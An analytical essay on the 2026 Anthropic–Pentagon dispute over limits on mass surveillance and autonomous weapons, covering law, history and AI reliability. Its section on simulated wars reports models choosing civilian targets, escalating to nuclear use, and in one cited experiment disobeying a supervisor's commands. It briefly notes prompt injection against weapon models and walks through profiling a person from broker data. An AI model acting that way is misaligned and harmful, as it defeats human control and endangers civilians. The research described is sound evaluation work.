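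A model might also be able to refuse. Amodei said that the dispute was about more than terms of use, because Claude has "a personality" and there are things it can reliably not do. A model that refused unlawful orders would restore some of the check that soldiers provide. But the supplier would have trained it to refuse, and the military could not replace it the way it replaces an officer. Built In's *Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?* explains that this would trouble officials because operations become uncertain when a system can determine which tasks to refuse.

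### Many purposes, and a supplier that stays involved

A fighter's few uses are mostly obvious from its design, but a language model has many more uses, most of them mundane. In *EMERGENCY POD* (Schneider, 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell calls AI a "bureaucratic technology" that summarises information and translates between the vocabularies of different military branches. Emmy Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in the same discussion that it is really good at writing a command centre's daily report. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) adds that AI's possible battlefield uses keep changing, unlike those of a gun or a jet engine.

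An obvious objection is that computers and spreadsheets are also general-purpose, and the firms that sell them to the Pentagon don't usually try to control what the military does with them. McGinn's worry about negotiating each use is also most serious when there are many possible uses. "Capability is not intention" is still true, but the variety of uses matters because it leaves the seller with much less evidence about the intention. A seller can infer roughly what an air force wants fighters for from the purchase itself, but can infer almost nothing from the purchase of a language model, and so has only the buyer's word.

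The supplier of an AI system also stays involved after the sale. An air force owns an aircraft once it is delivered, but an AI company keeps training new versions of its model and often runs them itself. This makes the company more responsible for how people use its product and gives the buyer more reason to fear the company. Built In notes that a lab can change its rules faster than a government can rewrite contracts, and that even a slightly tighter restriction can break a military workflow overnight. According to Fortune, Michael described the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic as a shocking realisation.

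This difference is easy to exaggerate. Modern fighters also depend on their manufacturers for software and spare parts. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it has no "kill switch" for AI in classified settings. Wiblin adds that the existing contract did not let the company suddenly cut the military off, even if it strongly objected to a use. If both statements are accurate, Anthropic's position on classified networks was much closer to Boeing's than either side tended to admit. Anthropic still had to decide what to train the next version to do, but an aircraft company can also decline to build a modification.

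### Newness, and limits that manufacturers do set

When the CBS interviewer, Jo Ling Kent, put the Boeing comparison to Amodei, he pointed to how new AI technology is. He said that a general has a pretty good understanding of how an aircraft works, whereas the computation that goes into AI models doubles every four months. Kent objected that the government would never catch up at that pace. Amodei replied that "there's only catching up once", because there are few issues even though the pace is fast.

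This works better for surveillance than for weapons. Congress could pass one law on buying bulk data, and it would still make sense when the next model came out. But the government would have to check whether each new version of a model was reliable enough to choose targets.

Wildeford draws a more precise contrast with aircraft. Engineers test Boeing's flight control software against known failure modes and certify it to specific tolerances, while language models are probabilistic and opaque. If he is right, the weapons limit has a precedent in aviation after all. Aircraft come with operating limits, such as a maximum speed and a maximum load on the wings, and nobody thinks that a manufacturer undermines civilian control of the military by stating them. Amodei's weapons limit was similar, because he presented it as a judgement about what the product could safely do and was willing to revisit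 it. But an air force can exceed a limit in the flight manual at its own risk, whereas Anthropic's limit was a condition of the contract. The surveillance limit has no counterpart in a flight manual, because Amodei's objection was that the model might be too effective at surveillance.

### Whether anyone would notice

A fighter that destroys an airliner leaves wreckage, radar tracks and grieving families. The Soviet government at first denied shooting down flight 007 but had to admit it within a week. Misuse of a language model may leave no such evidence. Asking a model to find patterns in a database of Americans' movements is technically the same task as asking it to find patterns in a database of truck deliveries. A strike also looks the same from the ground whether a machine or a person chose the target.

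Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, gives examples that are hard to classify even when all the facts are known. Cameras outside the Pentagon can legally film everyone who approaches and match their faces against those of known terrorists, which is surveillance of a great many people without individual suspicion. Health officials analyse vaccination records in bulk. A military planner might need data on where Americans live in an area the United States is considering bombing. Wittes supports Anthropic's lawsuit but thinks the company should define its surveillance limit much more precisely.

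A supplier that can't tell misuse from ordinary work won't know when the buyer has broken its promise, which counts against relying on a contract clause. Much the same problem counts against relying on existing law, because courts and inspectors also have to find out about misuse before they can act. The airliner comparison makes both kinds of limit look more dependable than they are, because an attack on an airliner is nearly impossible to hide.

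### The arithmetic of scale

In the interview that Salon quotes, Amodei described AI transcribing people's speech, working out who belonged to the opposition and making "a map of all 100 million". If a government had someone spend just ten minutes on each of 100 million residents, the work would take about 16.7 million hours. That is about 8,300 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

A government could hire 8,300 people and finish in a year. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of some 16 million. Mass surveillance was therefore possible with human labour, but it was expensive and shallow. Spending ten minutes a day on each person to keep the map current would take about 3 million full-time staff, roughly as many as the Pentagon employs, including soldiers.

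A model could make this search much cheaper. A person reads perhaps 2,500 words in ten minutes. If a model could process that many for one cent, a figure assumed for the arithmetic, going through all 100 million files would cost $1 million. The 8,300 employees would cost about $830 million at $100,000 each. *All Lawful Use* makes the same point without figures, arguing that scale and cost were the strongest disincentive to searching bought data for dissent and that AI removes both.

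The employees could also refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. An agency with thousands of analysts reading their neighbours' messages has thousands of potential whistleblowers, but a small team might be enough if a model did the reading.

The counterargument is that a supplier doesn't become responsible for preventing a harm just because the harm is larger. A bomber can kill far more people than a rifle can, and bomber manufacturers don't ask for promises about use either. Amodei partly agrees. He told CBS News that limits set by a company were "not tenable" in the long term and that Congress should act. But bombers need crews, and any large bombing campaign is visible to the whole world, whereas a government could build the map of 100 million people with a small staff and without anyone outside noticing.

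### The automated weapons that armed forces already buy

Autonomous missile defenses are a better comparison for Anthropic's weapons limit than the fighter. Horowitz notes that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. One is the Phalanx, a large rotating cannon on warships. If more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator can switch on an algorithm that picks targets and fires by itself. Michael made a similar case to Pirate Wires for Golden Dome, the proposed American missile shield. Some of its interceptors would have about 90 seconds to hit a missile from orbit, and putting people in space to take the shot is impractical.

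| | Fighter aircraft | Automated air-defence battery | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse | The pilot, until the moment of firing | The crew that switches on automatic mode, but nobody for each shot | Staff who check its output; nobody for each attack if it selects and attacks alone |
| Range of purposes | A few, mostly obvious from the design | One | Open-ended, from daily reports to choosing targets |
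| Supplier's role after delivery | Parts, maintenance and software | Parts, maintenance and software | New versions that may behave differently |
| Visibility of misuse | High | High | Often low, because it can look like ordinary analysis |
| People needed for misuse on a large scale | A pilot for each aircraft | A crew for each battery | Possibly a small team |
| Testing | Against known failure modes | Against a narrow set of threats | Difficult, because the tasks are so varied |

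Autonomy alone does not seem to justify a supplier's clause. Few people think the makers of the Phalanx should have asked for one forty years ago, even though automated air defences have had fatal accidents. Anthropic also seems to accept such systems. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, a defense official said Michael had asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile. According to the official, Amodei answered, in effect, that the military could call the company and work something out. Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defence. Michael told Pirate Wires that the company had been amenable on that point. The two sides were closest on a weapon with one purpose and a narrow set of targets, where waiting for a human decision could be fatal.

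The case for Anthropic's weapons limit therefore rests mostly on two concerns. A general-purpose model that is hard to test would make far more varied decisions, and fleets could be large enough to make soldiers unnecessary. A government that solved the testing problem would still have to address the concern about fleets.

For surveillance, a telephone company may be a better comparison than an aircraft or an air-defence battery. After September 11, the National Security Agency sought customers' call records from American telephone companies without court orders. Qwest, one of the largest, refused, according to a lawyer for its former chief executive. Its refusal is a precedent for a supplier declining to help the government watch Americans. But Qwest held its own customers' records and had legal duties to protect them, whereas Anthropic has no such relationship with the people in a database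 the government bought from someone else.

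## Whether existing law already forbids what the limits forbid

In Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance*, the Cornell law professor Michael Dorf asks why Anthropic needed two exceptions to a contract that let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, and why the Pentagon refused them. The exceptions covered mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. "Any lawful purpose" arguably excludes both already, because mass surveillance is not lawful and autonomous weapons in their present state would do so little to spare civilians that using them would probably break international law.

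Dorf argues that Anthropic wanted the limits because it rightly distrusted the Pentagon to interpret the law correctly and stay within it, and that the Pentagon opposed them because it wanted to be able to do both things they forbid. How good these explanations are depends on how much the law forbids.

The Pentagon said that existing law already forbids enough. Its spokesman, Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the Pentagon had no interest in either of the uses the limits forbid. Michael told Breaking Defense (2026) that the country has "a robust set of laws about surveillance", which had gone through the democratic process, and that the department had been issuing rules on autonomy for years. He told CBS News that, as a compromise, the Pentagon had offered to acknowledge those laws and policies in writing and had invited Anthropic to join its AI ethics board.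 A former Pentagon official quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) also thought the existing policies were sufficient, and that Anthropic was uncomfortable with how the military might use Claude, even if the use was legal.

An acknowledgement is weaker than a ban, though, because it gives the supplier only the protection that the law provides, as the Pentagon's lawyers interpret it.

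### What surveillance law covers

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so the police normally need a warrant to tap a phone or read someone's letters. In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people mostly lose this protection for information they give a company, such as the numbers they dial. It narrowed that rule in 2018 in *Carpenter v. United States*, holding that the police need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company.

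Intelligence agencies work under further rules. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a secret court whose permission an agency needs to wiretap a suspected spy inside the United States. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs much of the collection abroad. An agency that taps an undersea cable to look for terrorists will also pick up many Americans' messages. It can keep those messages but, according to the guest post on Astral Codex Ten, may search them only in a targeted way, such as by looking for one person it suspects of spying.

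Under these rules, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, cannot lawfully tap every phone in Ohio or search through everything it has incidentally collected from Americans. If that is what Parnell meant by mass surveillance, he was right that it is illegal.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the government uses the term "mass domestic surveillance" for searching its databases en masse, but not for building them, and it uses the word "collecting" in a similarly narrow way. In 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told Congress under oath that the NSA did not collect any type of data on millions of Americans, while the agency was gathering Americans' phone records in bulk.

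The history of those phone records also supports Dorf's point about trust. President George W. Bush's lawyers argued that his constitutional powers let him authorise the warrantless program that Qwest declined to help. Many Justice Department officials were appalled, and some threatened to resign without knowing what the program was. The government later moved the program under FISA, and the secret court repeatedly approved it. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the program, and Congress ended it the next month. A phone company that had agreed to "any lawful use" in those years would have had to hand over the records, because the government and a court both said the program was lawful.

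### Data that the government buys

Suppose Anna Reed, a nurse in Ohio, has a weather app on her phone that records her position every few minutes and passes it to a data broker. The broker sells a file on the movements of millions of phones, which it identifies only by their advertising IDs. A Pentagon intelligence agency buys the file, perhaps to look for people who are watching military bases.

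A model then processes the file. One phone is at a house in Columbus most nights and at a hospital most days. The model matches the house to a property record and the hospital to a staff directory, and infers that the phone is Anna Reed's. It adds her public social media posts and browsing records from a second broker. The agency now has a page showing where she sleeps, whom she visits, which church she attends, which two protests she went to in the spring and which immigration lawyers she has been reading about. The model can produce a page like this for nearly every phone in the file.

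No step clearly breaks the law. Nobody intercepted a message, so the agency didn't need the FISA court's approval. The agency paid the broker for the data rather than compelling it to hand the data over, so the government can argue that *Carpenter* does not apply. The Defense Intelligence Agency took this position in 2021, when it told Congress that it bought phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant. In *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that the law does not currently prohibit buying huge amounts of data and letting AI analyse it, though this may amount to mass surveillance.

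Jain is probably right about the purchase, but the profile is less clearly legal. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which seems to cover Reed's protests and her church. The act has exceptions, including one for authorised law enforcement, and Reed would have to learn that the file exists before she could sue over it. Astral Codex Ten goes further than Jain and describes giving every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score as a lawful use today. A judge might well disagree, but someone would first have to succeed in bringing a case.

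Some executive branch rules are stricter. Pentagon intelligence agencies may collect information about Americans only for an authorised mission, although their manual treats data that anyone can buy as publicly available. The applicable rules also depend on the legal authority for the work. Nolan notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency does some work under the part of federal law that governs military operations and some under the part that governs intelligence. The two kinds of work can look almost identical, so a ban on one could still allow the same analysis under the other.

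The executive can also withdraw its own rules. A 2024 framework from the Biden administration came quite close to Anthropic's limit by forbidding national security agencies to use AI to profile or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the memorandum behind that framework and its associated guidance. The new order forbids the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which on its face adds almost nothing to existing law. It also called for a classified annex, which might be stricter. The privacy group EPIC dismissed the order's language on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

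The Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, describes a system the military already uses, with Claude built in, that searches data from brokers, satellites, drones and social media to identify people and objects of interest. Profiling people in Ohio would require different data but probably similar software.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon was relying mainly on its own policy, Directive 3000.09. The directive requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". In a statement that Astral Codex Ten quotes, the government has called it "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon.

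Officials often say the directive requires more than it does. In 2021 a colonel who worked on defences against drones said that the policy required a human to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said he was "simply wrong". He was talking about the 2012 version, but the 2023 version has no such requirement either. In June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive explains how to get approval for weapons with no human in the loop. If Anthropic's negotiators heard the same assurance, they had reason to want it in the contract.

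The testing rules are more concrete. The military must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get more input from the operator. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and test later changes to the system. These rules address much of what Amodei said about reliability, but it is less clear how anyone would satisfy them with a language model.

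Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part at both stages. The third official is the undersecretary for research and engineering before development, and the undersecretary for acquisition before fielding. Before fielding, the officials check that people can exercise appropriate judgment, that testing has shown how the weapon performs in realistic conditions, and that lawyers have completed their review. Michael held the research post, so he was telling Anthropic to trust rules that he would help to apply.

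Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior approval. Neither do weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target objects and not people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. On a plain reading, the waiver does not extend to the requirements on testing and human judgment, which are in other parts of the directive.

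The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. A model that only ranks targets for an officer would probably fall outside it, even if the officer approved nearly everything the model proposed. CSIS argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring such a model under the directive.

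Outsiders cannot tell how strict the senior review is, or whether officials have ever rejected a proposal. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon.

### Whether the Pentagon has changed the directive

The department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress or its suppliers, and a revision was already likely when Michael cited the directive as a safeguard. Hegseth's January memo implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The June presidential order then required a revision.

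A week after the order, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what would protect American troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was not so concerned, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions about force. A Senate bill would do part of this.

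The 90-day deadline passed on September 3, and as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of the directive. Meanwhile, it has been preparing to use many more of these systems. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters for the military's scattered drone programs. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a November 30 memo sets a goal of having the command operating by October 2027. Many drones are remotely piloted, so a larger drone force need not be fully autonomous. But a supplier that relied on the directive in February 2026 could not have known what the directive would permit by the time that force existed.

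### What the law of armed conflict adds

A defense secretary cannot rewrite the law of armed conflict. The law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, follow the rule of proportionality, and take feasible precautions. American soldiers who deliberately kill civilians can go to prison. None of these rules mentions autonomy, and they apply whether a person or a machine picked the target.

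The law forbids some uses of autonomous weapons and allows others. Using a drone swarm that can't tell an ambulance from an armoured vehicle would be unlawful in a city, but could be lawful against warships far out at sea. Dorf's claim that today's autonomous weapons would likely break the law is most plausible for cities. He says he has no strong view on whether using such weapons would be wrong if they killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. As the weapons improve, the law will probably permit more uses of them.

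Before an attack, the military itself nearly always judges whether a weapon is good enough for a particular place. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of "All Lawful Use"* argues that adopting "all lawful use" as a universal principle for government AI risks widespread violations of human rights law and the law of armed conflict. Taken literally, the phrase does not permit any violation, but the danger is that the buyer decides what is lawful and the supplier has agreed in advance to accept that decision.

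Courts have not settled the extent of all lawful uses. In Anthropic's lawsuit, Judge Lin wrote that this question was "not for this Court to answer in this litigation". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes this with approval.

Existing law permits some of what Anthropic's limits would have forbidden, which resolves most of Dorf's puzzle. The surveillance limit would have covered purchased data, which the law mostly doesn't restrict. The weapons limit would have ruled out full autonomy everywhere for the time being, including against those warships. Anthropic therefore had a reason to want the limits even if it completely trusted the Pentagon's lawyers, and the Pentagon would have given up lawful options by accepting them.

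### What a refusal to promise shows

Many people treated the refusal as a confession. In a blog post, Dorf infers that Trump and Hegseth "want to be able to use AI" for both purposes. A summary of his longer column on Verdict, a legal commentary site, goes further, saying the refusal raises the inference that the administration intends to pursue both. These claims differ because the administration could want the option without planning to use it.

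The stronger inference depends on how often a buyer with no such intention would refuse anyway. Suppose an observer initially sees a 20% chance that the buyer intends the forbidden use, and that a buyer who intends it would refuse to promise 90% of the time. Out of 100 buyers like this one, 20 would intend the use and 18 of those would refuse.

If 60% of the other 80 buyers also refuse because they object on principle to a supplier setting terms, that adds 48 refusals. Only 18 of the 66 refusals then come from buyers who intend the use, so the observer's estimate should rise from 20% to 27%. If only 10% of the 80 refuse on principle, that adds 8 refusals, and the estimate should rise to 18 out of 26, or 69%.

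This is Bayes' theorem. With I for "intends the use" and R for "refuses to promise":

P(I | R) = P(R | I) × P(I) / [P(R | I) × P(I) + P(R | not I) × P(not I)]

The starting estimate matters as much as the rate of principled refusal. Keeping the 90% figure fixed gives:

| Estimate before the refusal | If 60% of buyers without the intention refuse | If 10% of them refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 32% |
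| 20% | 27% | 69% |
| 70% | 78% | 95% |

The rate is hard to estimate from the record, since suppliers rarely ask the Pentagon for such promises. But the Pentagon had several reasons to refuse even if it wanted neither use. One is McGinn's point about negotiating use cases, and another is the precedent that agreeing would set for other suppliers. Bond and Brumfiel quote a post in which Michael wrote that the department would always obey the law but would "not bend to whims of any one for-profit tech company". His offer to acknowledge existing law is consistent with this, because it conceded no authority to the company.

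However, the Pentagon signed its 2025 contract with Anthropic under the same defense secretary, knowing that the company set conditions. If officials had a principle against suppliers' limits, they either adopted it later or did not apply it then. Michael's remark about China also had little to do with who writes the terms. A rate of 60% seems more accurate than 10%, but not by much.

The Pentagon's threats against the company are also weak evidence that it wanted either of the forbidden uses. A buyer that wanted neither could have let the contract lapse and bought from someone else, but it might also have made threats to discourage other suppliers from asking for limits of their own.

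For weapons, the refusal adds little to what Pentagon officials had said openly. In an Associated Press story carried by The Republic, Michael said he needed a reliable partner "that'll work with me on autonomous". The story described the military's pursuit of greater autonomy for armed drone swarms and underwater vehicles. He also said the Pentagon was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. The bottom row of the table is therefore closer to the truth for weapons. That row is also less alarming than it sounds, because wanting autonomous weapons eventually, after testing, is compatible with Parnell's denial and not far from Amodei's own view.

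Surveillance is harder to judge, and the starting estimate should probably be lower. Parnell's denial should reduce that estimate only slightly, because a department that planned to build profiles of Americans would almost certainly deny the plan too.

The June 2026 order is better evidence, because no supplier was asking for anything. If the administration objected only to a company setting the limit, it could have set the limit itself by forbidding the bulk analysis of bought data about Americans. The published text contains no such ban, and the order rescinded the guidance that had forbidden profiling people for exercising their rights. This suggests that the administration at least did not mind having the option. But it is weak evidence of a plan, because new administrations often replace their predecessors' orders wholesale, and whoever drafted this one may have paid little attention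 to the line about profiling.

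## Whether AI is reliable enough to choose and attack targets

Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available, make too many mistakes to run them. Most of the dispute was about authority and trust, but this claim is empirical, and there is some evidence to judge it by.

### An argument that can expire

Amodei's objection would lapse if the machine never hit the wrong person, whereas people who believe that a machine should never decide to kill would still object. Amodei had offered joint research to make AI that reliable. But his statement named no error rate or test, so the Pentagon could not tell how reliable a model would have to be, and Anthropic would presumably have decided whether a model was good enough.

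Amodei gave a second reason, which might still apply if the weapons became more accurate. He wrote that without proper oversight, autonomous weapons "cannot be relied upon to exercise the critical judgment" of professional troops. He may have meant only the ability to tell a farmer from a fighter, which a better model could eventually have. But if he also meant refusing unlawful orders, a more accurate weapon could still obey them.

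According to SecurityWeek, Michael wanted a partner on autonomy because "someday it'll be real", which suggests that he did not think the technology was fully ready either. Anthropic wanted to do the research before permitting the use. The Pentagon wanted permission first, because an armed force that spends ten years designing a weapon around a model does not want to learn at the end that the supplier is still unconvinced.

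### How such a weapon can fail

An autonomous weapon can misidentify what its sensors pick up. US forces in Iran used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso* cites specialists who say Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven may have improved since that measurement, and recognising objects is not the main task of a language model.

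AI systems usually perform worse in conditions that their training data did not cover, such as unfamiliar terrain or a kind of truck common in only one country. Testing can reveal some of this, but it takes many trials. If a weapon picks a wrong target in a fraction p of its attacks, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without an error. The result holds only for the version they tested, in conditions like those in the trials.

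Enemies also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose, with disguises and decoys. If a system uses a language model, they could try planting text, because these models sometimes follow instructions hidden in their input.

Copies of the same model share its faults. Suppose a force sends out 1,000 drones, and each has a 1% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle. If the errors are independent, about 10 will, and almost certainly fewer than 25. Suppose instead that each mission has a 1% chance of a shared fault that makes every drone attack a civilian vehicle. The average is still 10 per mission, but in about 99 missions out of 100 no drone attacks a civilian vehicle, and in the other all 1,000 do. A commander could easily run fifty missions without seeing the fault.

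A person who approves each attack may catch some of these errors, but people tend to defer to a machine that is usually right, especially when they are short of time. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the US-Israeli campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people shared the work, so nobody had to decide at quite that pace, but Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review each target.

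### Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas seven minutes earlier and was following a commercial route. The crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook it for an attacking F-14 fighter. Sailors reported that it was descending, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. According to O'Connor, later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

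This partly supports automation, because the computer had the altitude right and the people under stress got it wrong. But the computer had not identified the aircraft. The airliner did not respond to the ship's radio warnings, so a system instructed to fire on any unresponsive aircraft that came too close would probably have killed the same 290 people.

The automation was more directly at fault during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23, the software of a Patriot air-defence battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew, who had to approve any launch, had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and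 that the army had trained its crews to trust the software.

The Patriot also had to distinguish a few missiles from many friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would have been false, even though it was right about friendly aircraft 99.99% of the time. This is only an illustration, because not every flight passed near a battery. An autonomous weapon searching for combatants in a city would face the same difficulty, because most of the people it detected would be civilians.

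### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have mostly tested language models as commanders and advisers, not as the part of a weapon that recognises targets. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts in which copies of GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 or LLaMA-3.1 acted as nations in a crisis and chose what to do over several turns. All three models selected civilian targets, with breach rates of 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on. The average score for the civilian casualties their strikes would cause rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

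These were off-the-shelf models, and Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how versions adapted for the military would behave. The differences between the models are probably more informative than the totals, because a military that chose a model on price would also be choosing, perhaps without knowing it, how often its planning software proposed hitting civilians.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and were described to the models only in words, without numbers showing how extreme each one was.

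| Share of the model's games in which it | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Went as far as threatening strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and this caused both of the all-out wars listed for GPT-5.2 in the bottom row. Gemini made the only deliberate choice to start an all-out war. No model made even a symbolic concession, however badly it was losing.

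GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game that had a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have concluded that it was passive. Weapons testers face the same problem, because their tests may leave out the time pressure of real combat.

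Payne's games are weak evidence about targeting, because a model that uses nuclear weapons in a simulation might still be good at telling a tank from a bus. They are better evidence about predictability, which Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) measured directly in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 9,514 prompts by varying the country and the framing. Eight models answered each prompt five times. On questions about escalating a crisis, a model's five answers all agreed only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea.

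The experiment probably overstates how erratic the models would be in a weapon. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the answer options on every run and let chance affect the models' answers through a setting that an engineer could turn down. The questions also had no correct answer, so a model that changed its mind had not necessarily made an error. Inconsistency is still a serious defect in a weapon, because testers can't certify a system that may attack a vehicle one day and ignore it the next in identical conditions.

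Checking a model is also harder than checking a missile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a Cold War treaty measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Nobody has a comparable instrument for finding dangerous behaviour in a model. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, think current safety methods cannot guarantee that frontier models will be reliable in military use. They cite a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues on 12 models, in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes. Stronger reasoning ability did not prevent this.

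Newer models have surpassed nearly all of the models tested, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how the best models of December 2026 perform. None of the tests measured how often a model picks the wrong target from real sensor data, which was the subject of Amodei's claim. His claim was plausible in February, but the public evidence for it is indirect.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts differ, and in March The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175.

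The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Just Security, satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 it became a separate, fenced-off school with playgrounds and brightly painted walls, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019 in a software tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Sources told CNN in July that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

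A preliminary US inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible and that outdated data had caused the error. The Pentagon had not released its final findings by November 26, so most of what is known about AI's role comes from unnamed officials, who disagree with one another.

In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who had built the target list over many years. On this account, AI might have prevented the strike, since comparing old and new satellite images or searching the internet would have revealed the school. In September, officials involved in the unpublished review told Bloomberg that relying too much on Palantir's technology was one of a cascade of preventable failures, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance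 on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Palantir denies this. It says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

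The two accounts are compatible. Analysts may have left a wrong label in the database, Maven may have passed it on, and officers may have trusted the result because it came from a system that was usually right. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues similarly that AI need not have created the bad intelligence, but that it turned the intelligence into decisions faster and left less opportunity to verify it. The September sources took part in the review, so they probably deserve more weight than the March ones.

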